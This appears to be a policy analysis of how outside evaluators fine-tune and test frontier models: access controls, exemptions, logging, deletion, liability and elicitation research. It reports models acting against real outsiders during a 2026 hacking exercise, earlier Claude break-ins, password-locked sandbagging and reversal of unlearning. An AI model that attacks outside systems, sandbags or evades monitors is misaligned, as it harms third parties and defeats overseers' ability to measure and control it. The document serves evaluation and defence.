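| Query limits | Misuse on a large scale | Too few attempts to find the model's best performance |
| Tool limits | Advice turning into action | No measure of what the model could do with ordinary tools |
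| Network isolation | Attacks on outside systems | Less realistic tests |
| Logging and monitoring | Accidents and misuse that nobody notices | Test questions exposed to whoever reads the logs |
| Expiry | Forgotten accounts and checkpoints | Possibly no time to check a surprising result |
| Deletion | Later theft or reuse | Nobody can question the same checkpoint again |
| Proof of deletion | A surviving copy | Staff time, without complete certainty |

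Letting evaluators store fine-tuned checkpoints but not export them is the best tradeoff, because evaluators can't leak files they never receive. In February 2023, Meta gave approved researchers its model LLaMA, and the full weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network.

Query limits are harder to set. Suppose the institute from the earlier examples wants ten answers to each of 500 test questions. One full test takes 5,000 queries, so a limit of 10,000 would let the institute repeat it once. That limit would slow down a thief who wanted to copy the model through its answers, but it would do little to stop one who wanted a single dangerous answer. A tight limit may also distort the results of tests in which the model works through a long task, since AISI has found that raising the cap on a model's computing power changes its measured ability. A limit therefore makes most sense as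 an alarm, set well above the evaluator's planned use, that pauses the account until someone has checked the activity.

### An exemption for a biological test

Suppose the institute wants to estimate the most help an attacker could get from the model in biology. It asks to train the helpful-only version on 1,000 expert diagnoses of mistakes in hazardous procedures, using a rank-256 adapter. This training file looks just like an attacker's, so the job needs an exemption from the usual commercial filters.

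The executive responsible for the company's safety framework is a better choice to grant permission than the team that runs the fine-tuning service, and the company's security team should also sign. The fine-tuning team shouldn't grant permission alone, because it may not have the expertise to judge the data. Someone at the institute who isn't working on the project should also approve, since the institute's staff will handle the answers.

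Governments can affect the decision too. The European Commission could presumably order a provider to lift these filters for an evaluation of its own. A developer's home government may oppose this. The Trump administration had asked US developers not to share unreleased models with AISI. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) relays a newspaper report from October that the administration had dropped the request. An exemption that both the company and the institute want could still fail for diplomatic reasons.

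According to Hurel and colleagues, OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme vets security researchers and gives them more permissive models, but it doesn't cover other fields. The programme is a useful precedent for deciding whom to trust, though vetting a user who will query a model is simpler than vetting a training job that will change how the model responds.

The exemption should apply to a project rather than an organisation. It would specify the base model, the purpose, the people, the number of jobs, the largest adapter and an end date. The filters could keep running on the file but record biological content instead of rejecting it, while still blocking categories unrelated to the test. The second filter, which scores the finished checkpoint's answers, could do the same. Its score would then be a useful finding because it measures how willing the checkpoint is to give harmful answers.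 The developer should also keep the checkpoint off the servers that ordinary customers use.

Someone qualified should still look at the data. If the reviewer reads 60 of the 1,000 examples at random, and 5 per cent of the file falls outside the agreed purpose, the chance of finding at least one such example is

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

If only five examples in the whole file are out of place, the chance drops to about 26 per cent. Sampling is therefore a reasonable check for careless mistakes by an honest evaluator, but it is a poor defence against a dishonest one, so the developer has to rely on vetting to guard against dishonesty. Reading every example would be safer but would take about 33 hours at two minutes each. It would also show the developer the institute's entire training set, which the institute may have good reasons to protect.

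To find the model's ceiling, the institute has to make the most dangerous checkpoint it can, so the hazard grows with the success of the test. But the institute often doesn't need to find the ceiling. If the developer's decision depends on whether the model can reach a certain level of capability, the institute can test after every few updates and stop once the model reaches it. This shows that the ceiling is at least that high, which is enough to require stronger safeguards. The institute should train further only if a higher level would change the decision.

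The institute can also limit how many people see the answers. An automatic grader could score all 5,000 and delete most of them, while two named biologists read a small sample to check for grading errors. Deleting answers makes grading errors harder to find, so the sample shouldn't be too small. Hurel and colleagues suggest assessing an evaluator's security before it gets access, and requiring it to tell the developer about any dangerous capability it finds within a set number of hours. The deadline is particularly useful because the original model may be only weeks from release.

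### The July 2026 incident

A model tested for hacking can act by itself, whereas in biology a person usually has to act on what the model writes. Hacking evaluations therefore also need controls on the systems around the checkpoint. AISI learned this in July 2026 from models it had not fine-tuned.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise on simulated networks, using seven models. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse and had given the models internet access so they could download tools. In ten runs, a model went beyond the exercise and acted against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

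According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of the 43 runs in which AISI used it, or 21 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved in one of its 35 runs, and the other five models in none of their 44. These rates may not carry over to other tests. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the model to believe that it couldn't solve the task without going out of bounds, but it also misbehaved in runs without that mistake.

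Better storage of the weights would not have prevented any of this. The models acted through an internet connection that AISI had given them, and none tried to break out of the sandbox, the sealed-off machine in which they worked. A hosted job is likely to have the same division, with the checkpoint on the developer's servers and the tools on the evaluator's, so the developer can do everything right and still have its checkpoint attack someone from the evaluator's network. A tuned checkpoint may also be riskier than the July models. AISI hadn't told those models to leave outsiders alone, partly because it hadn't been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction. A checkpoint that has just been trained on hacking tasks may have less of the restraint that alignment training provides.

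The incident also exposed a gap in the RUSI matrix, published two months earlier. Hurel and colleagues focused on human attackers and human mistakes, not models that misbehave on their own, and they gave tools and connections no rating for weaponisation. They meant the matrix to change as evidence came in, and after July that rating should probably be high.

Telling the model to behave is not a sufficient control. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) describes a rerun of the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. It also often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. Other companies' models behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree. AISI (2026) concluded that test environments must prevent harm whether or not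 the model behaves as expected.

An evaluator also cannot assume that its network is closed just because it meant to close it. In four earlier incidents, Claude models broke into real systems during tests that an evaluation partner had built for Anthropic. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but the environment was misconfigured and gave them access. As a simple precaution, an evaluator can run a harmless program inside the sandbox to try to reach the internet, and connect the checkpoint only after every attempt has failed.

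AISI has since tightened its controls on internet access, introduced monitoring that can flag or block actions during a run, and revised how it designs tests. The monitoring fills an important gap, because the misbehaviour in the July incident began on 25 July but the alert came on 28 July, from a general security system that wasn't designed to monitor the test. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

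These changes took time. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest hacking tests and could not resume most of its evaluation work until around the start of October, about two months later. An evaluator with only three weeks of access before a model's release would have lost all of it to such a delay, so it needs a secure environment before the access begins.

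The evaluator can recover much of the lost realism by copying the necessary tools into the sandbox beforehand and allowing connections only to a short list of addresses. It should also start every run on a clean machine with fresh accounts, because some of the July runs found and used material that an earlier run had left on the public internet. The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November 2026, recommends short-lived credentials and rehearsing an emergency shutdown. For a hosted checkpoint, both organisations should take part in the rehearsal, since the developer can switch off the model but only the evaluator can disconnect its tools.

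### Logs and forgotten access

Anthropic found one of its four incidents only because it had kept old logs. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, it came across a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident dating from January. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. If Anthropic had deleted its logs after 90 days, it would have lost the January evidence by May.

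A year therefore seems a sensible minimum for keeping logs of a dangerous checkpoint, but there is a conflict over who should keep them. AISI asks developers not to log its tests, because the questions lose their value if a developer can train on them. One solution is for the evaluator to keep the full transcripts while the developer records only who queried the checkpoint, when, and how much text went in and out. The developer could then notice a stolen login being used at an unusual hour, but the evaluator's own security staff would have to check whether named users were asking for things outside the test.

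Hurel and colleagues pay particular attention to access that stays open after its authorised period. They rate this risk high for fine-tuning because someone with lasting access could go on changing the model. Their only example is weak. A contractor had left a folder open to the public, containing guidance on which websites to use in fine-tuning Anthropic's models, and there was no sign that anyone had misused it. That was a badly configured folder, not an evaluator's account that nobody had closed. But the risk is familiar from ordinary computer security, and simple arithmetic shows how easily it arises. If a developer has 30 evaluator accounts to close by hand and a 2 per cent chance of overlooking each one, the chance that at least one survives is

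1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.45

Automatic expiry largely removes this problem, which is why Hurel and colleagues recommend it, together with regular searches for dormant accounts. The exemption from screening needs its own end date, because a forgotten exemption lets an intruder train new dangerous models with the filters off, rather than just use one old checkpoint through a forgotten login.

The drawback is that a deadline may fall in the middle of an investigation. The institute could have the right to one short extension if it reports an unexpected result. The developer's security team would check the list of users again before granting it.

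### What to delete and what to keep

Deleting a checkpoint does little if the training file and settings stay on the same servers. A job of 1,000 examples takes only minutes of computing, so anyone with permission to start jobs could recreate the checkpoint. The developer should also delete the institute's training file and any intermediate checkpoints.

The developer can make its deletion more credible by encrypting each checkpoint with a separate key from the start and destroying the key at the end. Destroying the key makes all encrypted backups unreadable, even ones that the staff have forgotten. The developer can also give the institute a signed record of where the checkpoint was stored and when the key was destroyed, and let an independent auditor inspect the process. None of this rules out that someone saved a decrypted copy beforehand. "Proof of deletion" is therefore evidence that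 the developer followed a sound procedure, and an institute that needs more assurance has to rely on penalties in the contract.

Deletion also makes replication harder, and other researchers may want to check an alarming result. In most cases they don't need the original checkpoint. If the institute keeps its training file, test questions, scores and transcripts, and the developer keeps the exact version of the base model and a record of the settings and software, the two can repeat the run together. The new checkpoint won't be identical, because small numerical differences between runs add up, but three or four repetitions should give similar scores if the original finding was sound. This works only while the developer can still run the base model, so the agreement should require the developer to keep it usable for at least as long as the finding may influence decisions.

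A rerun is less useful if the finding concerns something rare, such as a single checkpoint that began to deceive its testers. The checkpoint is then the evidence, and it may be worth keeping for six months or so. Adapters are small enough to store easily. On a model with 594 billion weights, a rank-256 adapter might have about 37 billion numbers, or 74 gigabytes at two bytes each. The adapter is also useless to a thief who doesn't have the original model. The developer could encrypt it and split the key with the institute so that neither can open it alone.

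The institute's own archive needs protection as well. The training file may be the most dangerous item left after the checkpoint is gone, because an attacker could use it to fine-tune an open model. The public report should therefore give the scores and the general method but leave out the training examples.

### Who answers for misuse

Hurel and colleagues assign each control either to the developer or to the developer and the evaluator jointly. The developer handles all the technical controls, while both sides handle contracts. This is a reasonable way to divide the work, but it doesn't determine who is responsible when something goes wrong, since each side could easily have expected the other to act on a joint control.

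The agreement would be clearer if it assigned responsibility to whoever controlled the part that failed. The developer would be responsible if an intruder took the checkpoint from its servers, and the institute would be responsible if one of its named users passed on a dangerous answer or its sandbox had an open connection. Both would share the risk of a hazardous job they had knowingly approved, and the signatures on the exemption would show who accepted it.

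AISI more or less followed this principle in July. It acknowledged that its test design had partly enabled the behaviour, alerted GitHub and contacted other people affected. Its investigation found no real-world harm, so the question of who would have to pay compensation didn't arise.

Evaluators may hesitate to accept these terms, particularly small non-profits that couldn't afford a large claim. Hurel and colleagues suggest a safe harbour, a promise not to pursue researchers who act in good faith. The developer can promise not to sue an evaluator or close its account for producing a dangerous checkpoint within the agreed limits, but it can't make that promise on behalf of a third party whose systems the checkpoint attacks. A small evaluator would need insurance against that risk or the developer's agreement to cover its losses. Without either, it would be wise to leave the most hazardous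 jobs to a government institute.

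## Protecting the developer's weights and the evaluator's data

Even if a developer keeps every checkpoint on its own servers, the numbers it returns to the evaluator can reveal information about its model. The evaluator, in turn, has to send its questions and training data to the company it is testing. Many measures that protect one side expose the other or make its work harder, so the two sides need to address both problems in the same agreement.

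### What returned numbers disclose

An evaluator with grey-box access may receive a score for every possible next token. The model's last layer calculates these scores from a single list of activations, whose length is the model's width. If the width is 8,192 and the model chooses among 128,000 tokens, all 128,000 scores depend on only 8,192 numbers. The scores therefore can't vary freely, and their pattern depends on the width and the last layer's weights. Charnock and colleagues cite 2024 research by Carlini and others showing that outsiders can use detailed outputs to work out a model's width and part of its last layer.

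That would be a real but limited loss. A last layer of this size has 128,000 × 8,192 weights, or about 1.05 billion, which is about 0.1 per cent of a trillion-parameter model. Nobody could run the model with that layer alone. The model's width may be more useful to a competitor, as a clue to how the developer built it. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) note in *Position* that companies often leave such details out of their technical reports for competitive reasons. Charnock and colleagues warn that activations and gradients could expose more, possibly including other weights.

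The amount of data is a natural first measure of the risk. These are the sizes at two bytes per number:

| What the server returns | Numbers | Size |
|---|---|---|
| One test score | 1 | 2 bytes |
| A finished linear probe | 8,193 | 16 KB |
| One layer's activations for one token | 8,192 | 16 KB |
| All next-token scores at one position | 128,000 | 256 KB |
| One layer's activations for a million tokens | 8.2 billion | 16 GB |
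| Full weight gradient of a trillion-parameter model, one training step | 1 trillion | 2 TB |

The gradient from a single step is as large as the model, but it describes how the weights should change, not what they are. Adding up every update from a training run gives the difference between the tuned model and the original, but not the weights of either. A large file can also be repetitive. If an evaluator sends the same prompt a million times, it gets 16 GB of activations made up of the same 8,192 numbers repeated.

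Even a small file can disclose a secret. Anyone who receives the finished probe can find the model's width by counting the probe's entries, without Carlini's methods. The two averages that a server returns for a mean-difference probe also reveal it. A developer that wants to keep the width secret therefore has to leave the probe on the server and return only its score for each prompt. Ten million tokens of answers take up only about 40 MB as plain text, but a rival could train its own model to imitate them.

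### Defences and their costs

Tlaie and Farrell (2025) classify threats to remote evaluation by the attacker's capacity and intent. This helps because the evaluator is rarely the worst threat. A toxicologist working for an evaluator who leaves a laptop on a train has no hostile intent and probably couldn't reconstruct anything from the files, while a foreign intelligence service that steals her login has both the intent and the skill. A contract may make the toxicologist more careful, but it won't affect the intelligence service. Tlaie and Farrell's defences include limits on outputs and access, slower connections, tamper-evident logs and legal safeguards.

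Throttling, or slowing the connection, works well against the theft of whole files but does not protect a small secret like the model's width. At 1 MB per second, copying 2 TB of weights would take 23 days, which gives the developer time to notice. The institute's 800-prompt probe needs only 13 MB of activations, which would take 13 seconds. Throttling seriously delays an evaluator only if it wants every layer. Activations for a million tokens from all 80 layers would take 15 days, most of a typical testing period.

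Returning only scores or summaries protects far more, but the evaluator can no longer see the reasons for a result. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, demonstrated this approach with OpenMined, which develops privacy software. EleutherAI hosted a private training dataset of over 200,000 documents, and an outside evaluator wanted to know whether it covered three biological agents. The evaluator wrote a keyword search and tested it on mock data in the same format. EleutherAI reviewed the code, ran it on the real documents and released only a summary.

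The search for influenza found 57 per cent of the relevant documents, and only 21 per cent of the documents it returned were relevant. Inspecting the results showed that many of the missed documents concerned products and reagents. Evaluators who see only the summary can't do this, so they may not learn how to improve the search. The partners concluded that evaluators need to measure how well their methods work before running them remotely. The partners examined training data rather than a model's internals, but evaluators who received only a disappointing AUROC from a probe would have a similar problem.

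Rounding interferes less with the evaluation and mainly affects results for individual questions. Suppose ten training updates raise the log-probability of the right diagnosis by 0.02 on each of 500 questions. If the server rounds to the nearest 0.1, about four questions in five will show no change and the rest will show a rise of 0.1. The average is still about 0.02, give or take 0.002, so the institute can measure the overall improvement but can't tell which questions improved. Random noise has a similar effect. Averaging also helps an attacker, so rounding and noise slow an attack but don't prevent it. If the server adds noise, it should add the same noise whenever it receives the same prompt, or the user could remove most of it by repeating the request and averaging the results.

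A quota limits how much averaging anyone can do. It should cap the amount of data returned as well as the number of queries, because one query can return a single score or gigabytes of activations. A limit of 130 MB would let the institute collect the data for its probe ten times, but is less than 1 per cent of the activations for a million tokens. The limit would leave the institute less room to explore other layers or recover from a mistake. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind and xAI gave outside testers higher quotas for ordinary prompting than the public, with Google DeepMind adjusting them to each tester's needs, while Z.ai set no limit.

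Running approved code on the server, as EleutherAI did, lets the evaluator design its own analysis without moving the data. But the developer has to read the code, which takes time and exposes the evaluator's method. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports that legal agreements and code review were a bigger bottleneck than computing in early pilots of confidential testing.

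Contracts don't limit the test itself, though they often restrict what the evaluator can publish. Anthropic and xAI told the Future of Life Institute that evaluators could publish after company review and possible redaction. OpenAI applied a similar rule to tests before release, while Z.ai required no approval after release. Bucknall and colleagues think a thorough legal agreement could plausibly address the risk that an evaluator works out the model's width. That seems right for an institute with good security and a reputation to protect, though a contract can't prevent theft.

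It also can't make people forget what they have learned. Charnock and colleagues worry that an evaluator who works with several companies may accidentally carry knowledge between them. CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, complained in its *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026) that the draft EU rules let one expert evaluate competing providers. The final Regulation doesn't forbid this, but it requires experts to commit to confidentiality and the Commission to assess their security before appointing them. A ban would have made experts harder to find, because few people have the necessary skills.

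No single defence suits every threat. The only reliable protection against a skilled intruder is not to send the data, so a sensible start is to return scores by default and throttle everything else. After checking an evaluator's security, the developer can then return individual activations if the evaluator needs them, under a contract and a quota.

### What the evaluator has to hide

Bucknall and colleagues argue that most proposals for deeper access protect only the developer. They call the two-sided difficulty the mutual privacy problem and define it with sets. Let P be what a party wants to keep private and R what it requires from the other, with D for the developer and E for the evaluator. The problem is mutual if

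P_D ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_D ≠ ∅

Each side requires something that the other wants to hide. In the institute's test, the institute needs the developer's activations, and the developer needs information about the institute's activity on the server. Bucknall and colleagues count assurances as information, which matters because the developer has no particular need to read the institute's questions about laboratory procedures. It needs to know that the institute is staying within the agreed test, and a third party could assure it of that.

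If a model can solve 40 per cent of a test's questions but has memorised the answers to a tenth of them because they leaked into its training data, it will score 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4, or 46 per cent. Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in the training of about half of 31 models. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the risk of such leaks is why testers ran OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" part of the ARC-AGI reasoning test and kept the fully private part off the company's servers.

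In a test for dangerous abilities, a score that is too low is worse than one that is too high. A developer that has the questions could train the model to refuse or fail them, which would lower the score but leave the model about as dangerous as before. This could happen without bad faith, for example if an engineer finds alarming exchanges in the logs and adds them to the next round of refusal training.

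Evaluators may want to hide their methods for the same reason. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with Volkswagen, whose cars had software that used steering position, speed and other signs to recognise an official emissions test and then change how the emission controls worked. An AI developer would not need such software, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the model throughout.

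Classified material raises a different problem because the leak itself does the harm, not a distorted score. A government's questions about cyberattacks may contain sensitive facts, and even harmless questions could reveal what its experts know or fear. The developer's staff may not have clearance to read them. The institute's 1,000 worked diagnoses are not classified, but they are also hazardous. They could be stolen, or the developer might accidentally include them in later training, which could give the public model the skill that the institute was only testing for.

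When evaluators keep their methods secret, developers have a harder time helping them. After METR's predecessor audited one of Anthropic's models, the company wrote that it could have helped the auditors find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that independence may be worth some duplicated work, and that a developer can usually help by telling the evaluator more about the model. For example, a developer can recommend a learning rate without seeing the test questions.

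In an ordinary hosted job, the server has to read the training file and every question. Secure enclaves and cryptographic methods may eventually remove this need, but in their pilot with a Google model, Trask and colleagues only asked the model questions and didn't train it. For now, the institute can at least keep its marking scheme and analysis on its own computers. It can keep its grader there too if the service lets it calculate rewards locally, as Tinker does.

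The institute can also check for leaks afterwards. It could divide 500 questions at random, use half this year, and use all 500 on next year's model. A much higher score on the previously used half would suggest that those questions leaked. The check is crude because, with 250 questions in each half, chance alone can easily produce a gap of up to about nine percentage points.

### Logs and Article 2(3)

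The evaluator's data is hardest to protect from the developer's logs, which preserve everything the evaluator sends. Google DeepMind, xAI and Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that they neither logged nor kept evaluators' inputs and outputs. Anthropic used settings that prevented storage, and OpenAI offered such settings on request where technically feasible. The EU's Code of Practice forbids signatories from storing or analysing material from external evaluators' test runs without the evaluators' express permission. But Bucknall and colleagues point out that an evaluator generally can't verify such promises, and Trask and colleagues add that data can leak by accident even when everyone intends to honour them.

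Developers have good reasons to keep logs, especially for more capable models. Since 9 June 2026, under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Anthropic has kept prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days, even for most business customers whose data it previously didn't keep. The company explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping that one gets past the safeguards. An evaluator trying to elicit a model's best performance may do the same, so a developer that sees only single requests can't easily tell the evaluator from someone using the evaluator's stolen login.

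Article 2(3) of the EU's new Regulation mostly favors the evaluator. The European Commission may require a provider to disable any logging that could "track or record" the Commission's access, "to the extent necessary" for the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. The March 2026 draft, as quoted in PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026), went slightly further and let the Commission make providers "disable and remove" such measures. The Regulation omits "remove", so a provider can presumably leave its logging software installed and switch it back on afterwards.

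Commenters on the draft had disagreed about the power to have logs disabled. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) welcomed it because a provider could otherwise watch the Commission's tests and adapt the model's behaviour. CCIA Europe wanted the Commission to drop it, arguing that disabling logs conflicts with Article 55(1)(d) of the AI Act, which requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable models, and possibly with duties to other regulators. It proposed confidentiality commitments and controlled evaluation environments instead.

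Both arguments are partly right. Uuk's concern is serious if the provider can read the questions while testing continues. But the provider doesn't need logs to know that a test is under way, because the Commission has to send it a formal decision requesting access. A provider that wanted to cheat could give the Commission's account a more cautious version of the model without recording anything. Disabling logs therefore does more to keep the questions secret than to prevent the provider from manipulating the result.

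CCIA Europe's legal objection seems overstated, since switching off some records for one account needn't make the provider's security inadequate overall. Its practical objection is stronger, because a provider that had disabled every log might never find out that someone had stolen a Commission expert's login. But CCIA Europe's own proposal would again leave evaluators relying on promises they can't check.

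The words "to the extent necessary" leave room to disable some records and keep others. A record of a prompt's contents could compromise the test, but a record that an account was active at 3 a.m. and downloaded 2 GB poses little risk, because the provider already knows that the Commission is testing the model. The Commission should therefore rarely need to disable connection records. In a hosted training job, it would also be unwise to disable job records such as the settings, software version and loss figures, because the evaluator needs them to interpret its results.

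### Who could hold the logs

Keeping the full transcripts with the evaluator and only the connection records with the developer resolves much of the conflict. This arrangement fails if the wrongdoer works for the evaluator, since the evaluator could then overlook or delete the evidence.

Anthropic planned to introduce a similar arrangement for business customers in phases from autumn 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, customers can keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage under their own encryption keys. Automated systems still look for misuse, but they send alerts to the customer, and nobody at Anthropic reads them. If this works as described, a developer can monitor for misuse automatically without holding the logs. An outside evaluator would still have to let the developer's software process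 its questions, and the developer would still depend on the evaluator to act on an alert.

A third party could remove that dependence. Bucknall and colleagues suggest a neutral intermediary that sees the whole evaluation and gives each side only the information it needs. For the institute's test, this could be an audit firm that both sides choose. The developer would record who connected, when, and how much data the server returned, while the firm received an encrypted copy of every prompt and answer. The firm would run checks agreed in advance and tell the developer only whether the activity stayed within the agreed test. It would open particular entries after a break-in or serious incident, but otherwise release nothing more to the developer. This would also address Uuk's concern about a provider adapting its model. Each entry could include a code calculated from the previous entry, so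 anyone checking the log would notice a later change.

The firm would need little storage. Five thousand answers of 1,000 tokens take up about 20 MB, and the firm needn't store activations, because the developer can recalculate them from the prompts as long as it keeps the model. Getting both sides to trust the firm would be harder. It would hold secrets from both, which would make it an attractive target, and Bucknall and colleagues expect developers to resist giving up some of their control. The institute would still rely on the developer not to make a second copy of the text as it passes through the server. More generally, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an "implementation gap" between the secure auditing infrastructure that is possible and what developers and evaluators use.

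Classified tests need a different arrangement, because an audit firm may be barred from reading the questions, just as the developer is. The government institute should keep the full transcripts, and a separate government security office should review them. The developer would keep its connection records, tightly limit the data returned, and have the right to suspend the account if the activity looked wrong, but it would have to accept the government's word about what the questions contained.

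## What fine-tuning reveals about a model's capabilities

Suppose the institute fine-tunes the model on 1,000 worked diagnoses, and the tuned checkpoint still can't diagnose mistakes in hazardous procedures. The institute would like to conclude that the model cannot do this to a dangerous degree. The test alone doesn't justify that conclusion, because the model might have done better with different training. Credible elicitation is an argument that fills the gap with five premises:

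1. The developer trained the right model.
2. The job ran as specified.
3. The data, method and computing power matched what a real adversary could use.
4. The model did not resist the training.
5. The evaluator reported the result in full.

If any premise is false, the model may be more capable than it looked. Job records and audits can support the premises about the model, the job and the report. Fine-tuning experiments have to support the other two, that the training matched a real adversary's and that the model didn't resist it.

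Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* treats misuse by people and deliberate underperformance by the model as separate problems. To estimate what a human adversary could do, the evaluator has a red team stand in for the adversary and compares the two groups' skill and labour. A hundred full-time contractors, for example, are probably more capable than the likely pool of lone terrorists. The estimate is harder when the model may hold back in the test and perform better after release. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues that behavioural tests put no upper limit on an uncooperative model's ability, since the model can behave exactly like one that lacks the ability.

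Developers seldom report training of this kind. When the Future of Life Institute compared how eight companies tested their 2025 models, it listed prompting, tools, repeated attempts and helpful-only versions, but no fine-tuning on the dangerous task itself. *AI companies should be safety testing the most capable* quotes a researcher who helped start such testing in 2022 and was "surprised and sad" that task-specific fine-tuning was still not the norm almost three years later. The omission could matter a lot because, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026), METR found that elicitation method affected performance on some agentic tasks much more than model version did.

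### Skills hidden behind a password

To test whether fine-tuning uncovers hidden ability, researchers need models whose ability they already know. Greenblatt and colleagues made some by training capable models on answers from a strong model when the prompt contained a password and from a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the good answers without the password.

Researchers locked models of about 7 billion parameters on writing code, solving maths problems, criticising faulty code and answering multiple-choice questions. For the three tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, possibly because a one-letter answer contains little information and is easy to memorise. Training on one category of maths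 problem also unlocked the others.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. Locked models trained on demonstrations from Llama 7B, a weaker model, outperformed it but often remained far below their true level, however many demonstrations they received. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens an evaluation in which Anthropic trained Claude 3 on answers from an earlier Claude. The institute could have the same problem if the model can diagnose mistakes better than the institute's experts can.

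Reinforcement learning with a grader avoids this problem. In one version, the locked model wrote 640 answers in each of 50 rounds, and the researchers trained it on the best 64 each time. This recovered most of the hidden skill at writing and criticising code. It worked less well for maths, where the locked model imitated a model so weak that it rarely produced a correct solution to reward.

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) added a second kind of lock, called circuit-breaking, which disrupts a model's internal representations of the hidden subject. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) summarises the earlier paper's main finding, which was that fine-tuning recovered the hidden abilities but steering failed.

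Le and colleagues also found a likely reason by studying eleven password-locked models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Accuracy stayed low until one component of the activations came close to its value in an honest reference, so changing it by slightly too little had no effect. Setting the component to that value recovered 94 to 101 per cent of the lost performance, about as much as fine-tuning.

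An evaluator with a steerable endpoint but no training access might therefore still unlock a model. It would first have to find the right component, which Le and colleagues found differs depending on whether prompts, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning caused the sandbagging. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) warns that a bad actor could use the same knowledge to train sandbagging that resists such interventions. Fine-tuning doesn't require the evaluator to know how the sandbagging works, and *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) still calls it the most widely adopted approach.

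These results are good evidence that fine-tuning can recover abilities that earlier fine-tuning hid, but weaker evidence that it can recover abilities hidden in other ways. In a toy experiment with very small models, Greenblatt and colleagues found that a lock present from the start of training took two to four times as much data to undo as one added afterwards.

### Knowledge that developers tried to remove

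A developer may also try to delete dangerous knowledge from a finished model, which researchers call unlearning. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested whether the knowledge really goes. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, saved eight checkpoints from each, and added one published model, for a total of 65. They then tried to restore the models' knowledge of hazardous biology with five attacks that change only the prompt and six that tamper with the weights or activations. These are some of the scores on a multiple-choice test where guessing gives 25 per cent:

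| Unlearning method | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

An evaluator who could only prompt the model in the third row would have found almost none of the knowledge, but fine-tuning could recover most of it. The fine-tuning attacks used at most 128 examples and 16 updates. For six of the eight methods, one update on 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 points. The model in the last row was the most resistant to these attacks, but unlearning also ruined its ability to hold a conversation.

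Fine-tuning can also help evaluators estimate what adversaries could do with prompts alone. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack. It did at least as well as a private prompt attack from the AI Security Institute on 60. Che and colleagues compare this use of fine-tuning to testing a building under a heavier load than it will ever carry. Fine-tuning did worse on a few models, so evaluators have good reason to try prompts too. All 65 models also derive from one small Llama model, so the results may not hold for larger models from other companies. *TamperBench* (2026) now provides a standard set of attacks and tests for checking this more widely.

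### Why training removes sandbagging more easily than it detects it

Taylor and colleagues asked their blue team to decide which of five models were sandbagging, a harder task than recovering performance. Two were sandbagging, and the other three were harmless models with misleading behavior. In 160 person-hours without training access, the blue team classified one model correctly. With training access and another 80 person-hours, it classified two correctly.

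For each test, the team trained the suspect model for many passes on one transcript of a stronger Claude model solving a problem, then kept the version that scored best. Cedar, a model that sandbagged on almost everything, improved so much that the team confidently identified it. But a harmless model called Baobab also gained 10 points on difficult science questions, and so did the team's trusted reference model on a reasoning test. Most models scored nearly 100 per cent at noughts and crosses because their opponent always played the same way and the transcript contained the winning moves.

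A higher score after training can mean that the model was deliberately holding back (sandbagging), or only that it had misunderstood the format or received a poor prompt. Evaluators don't need to tell these causes apart to measure the model's best performance, since training corrects all of them, but they do need to before accusing the model of sandbagging.

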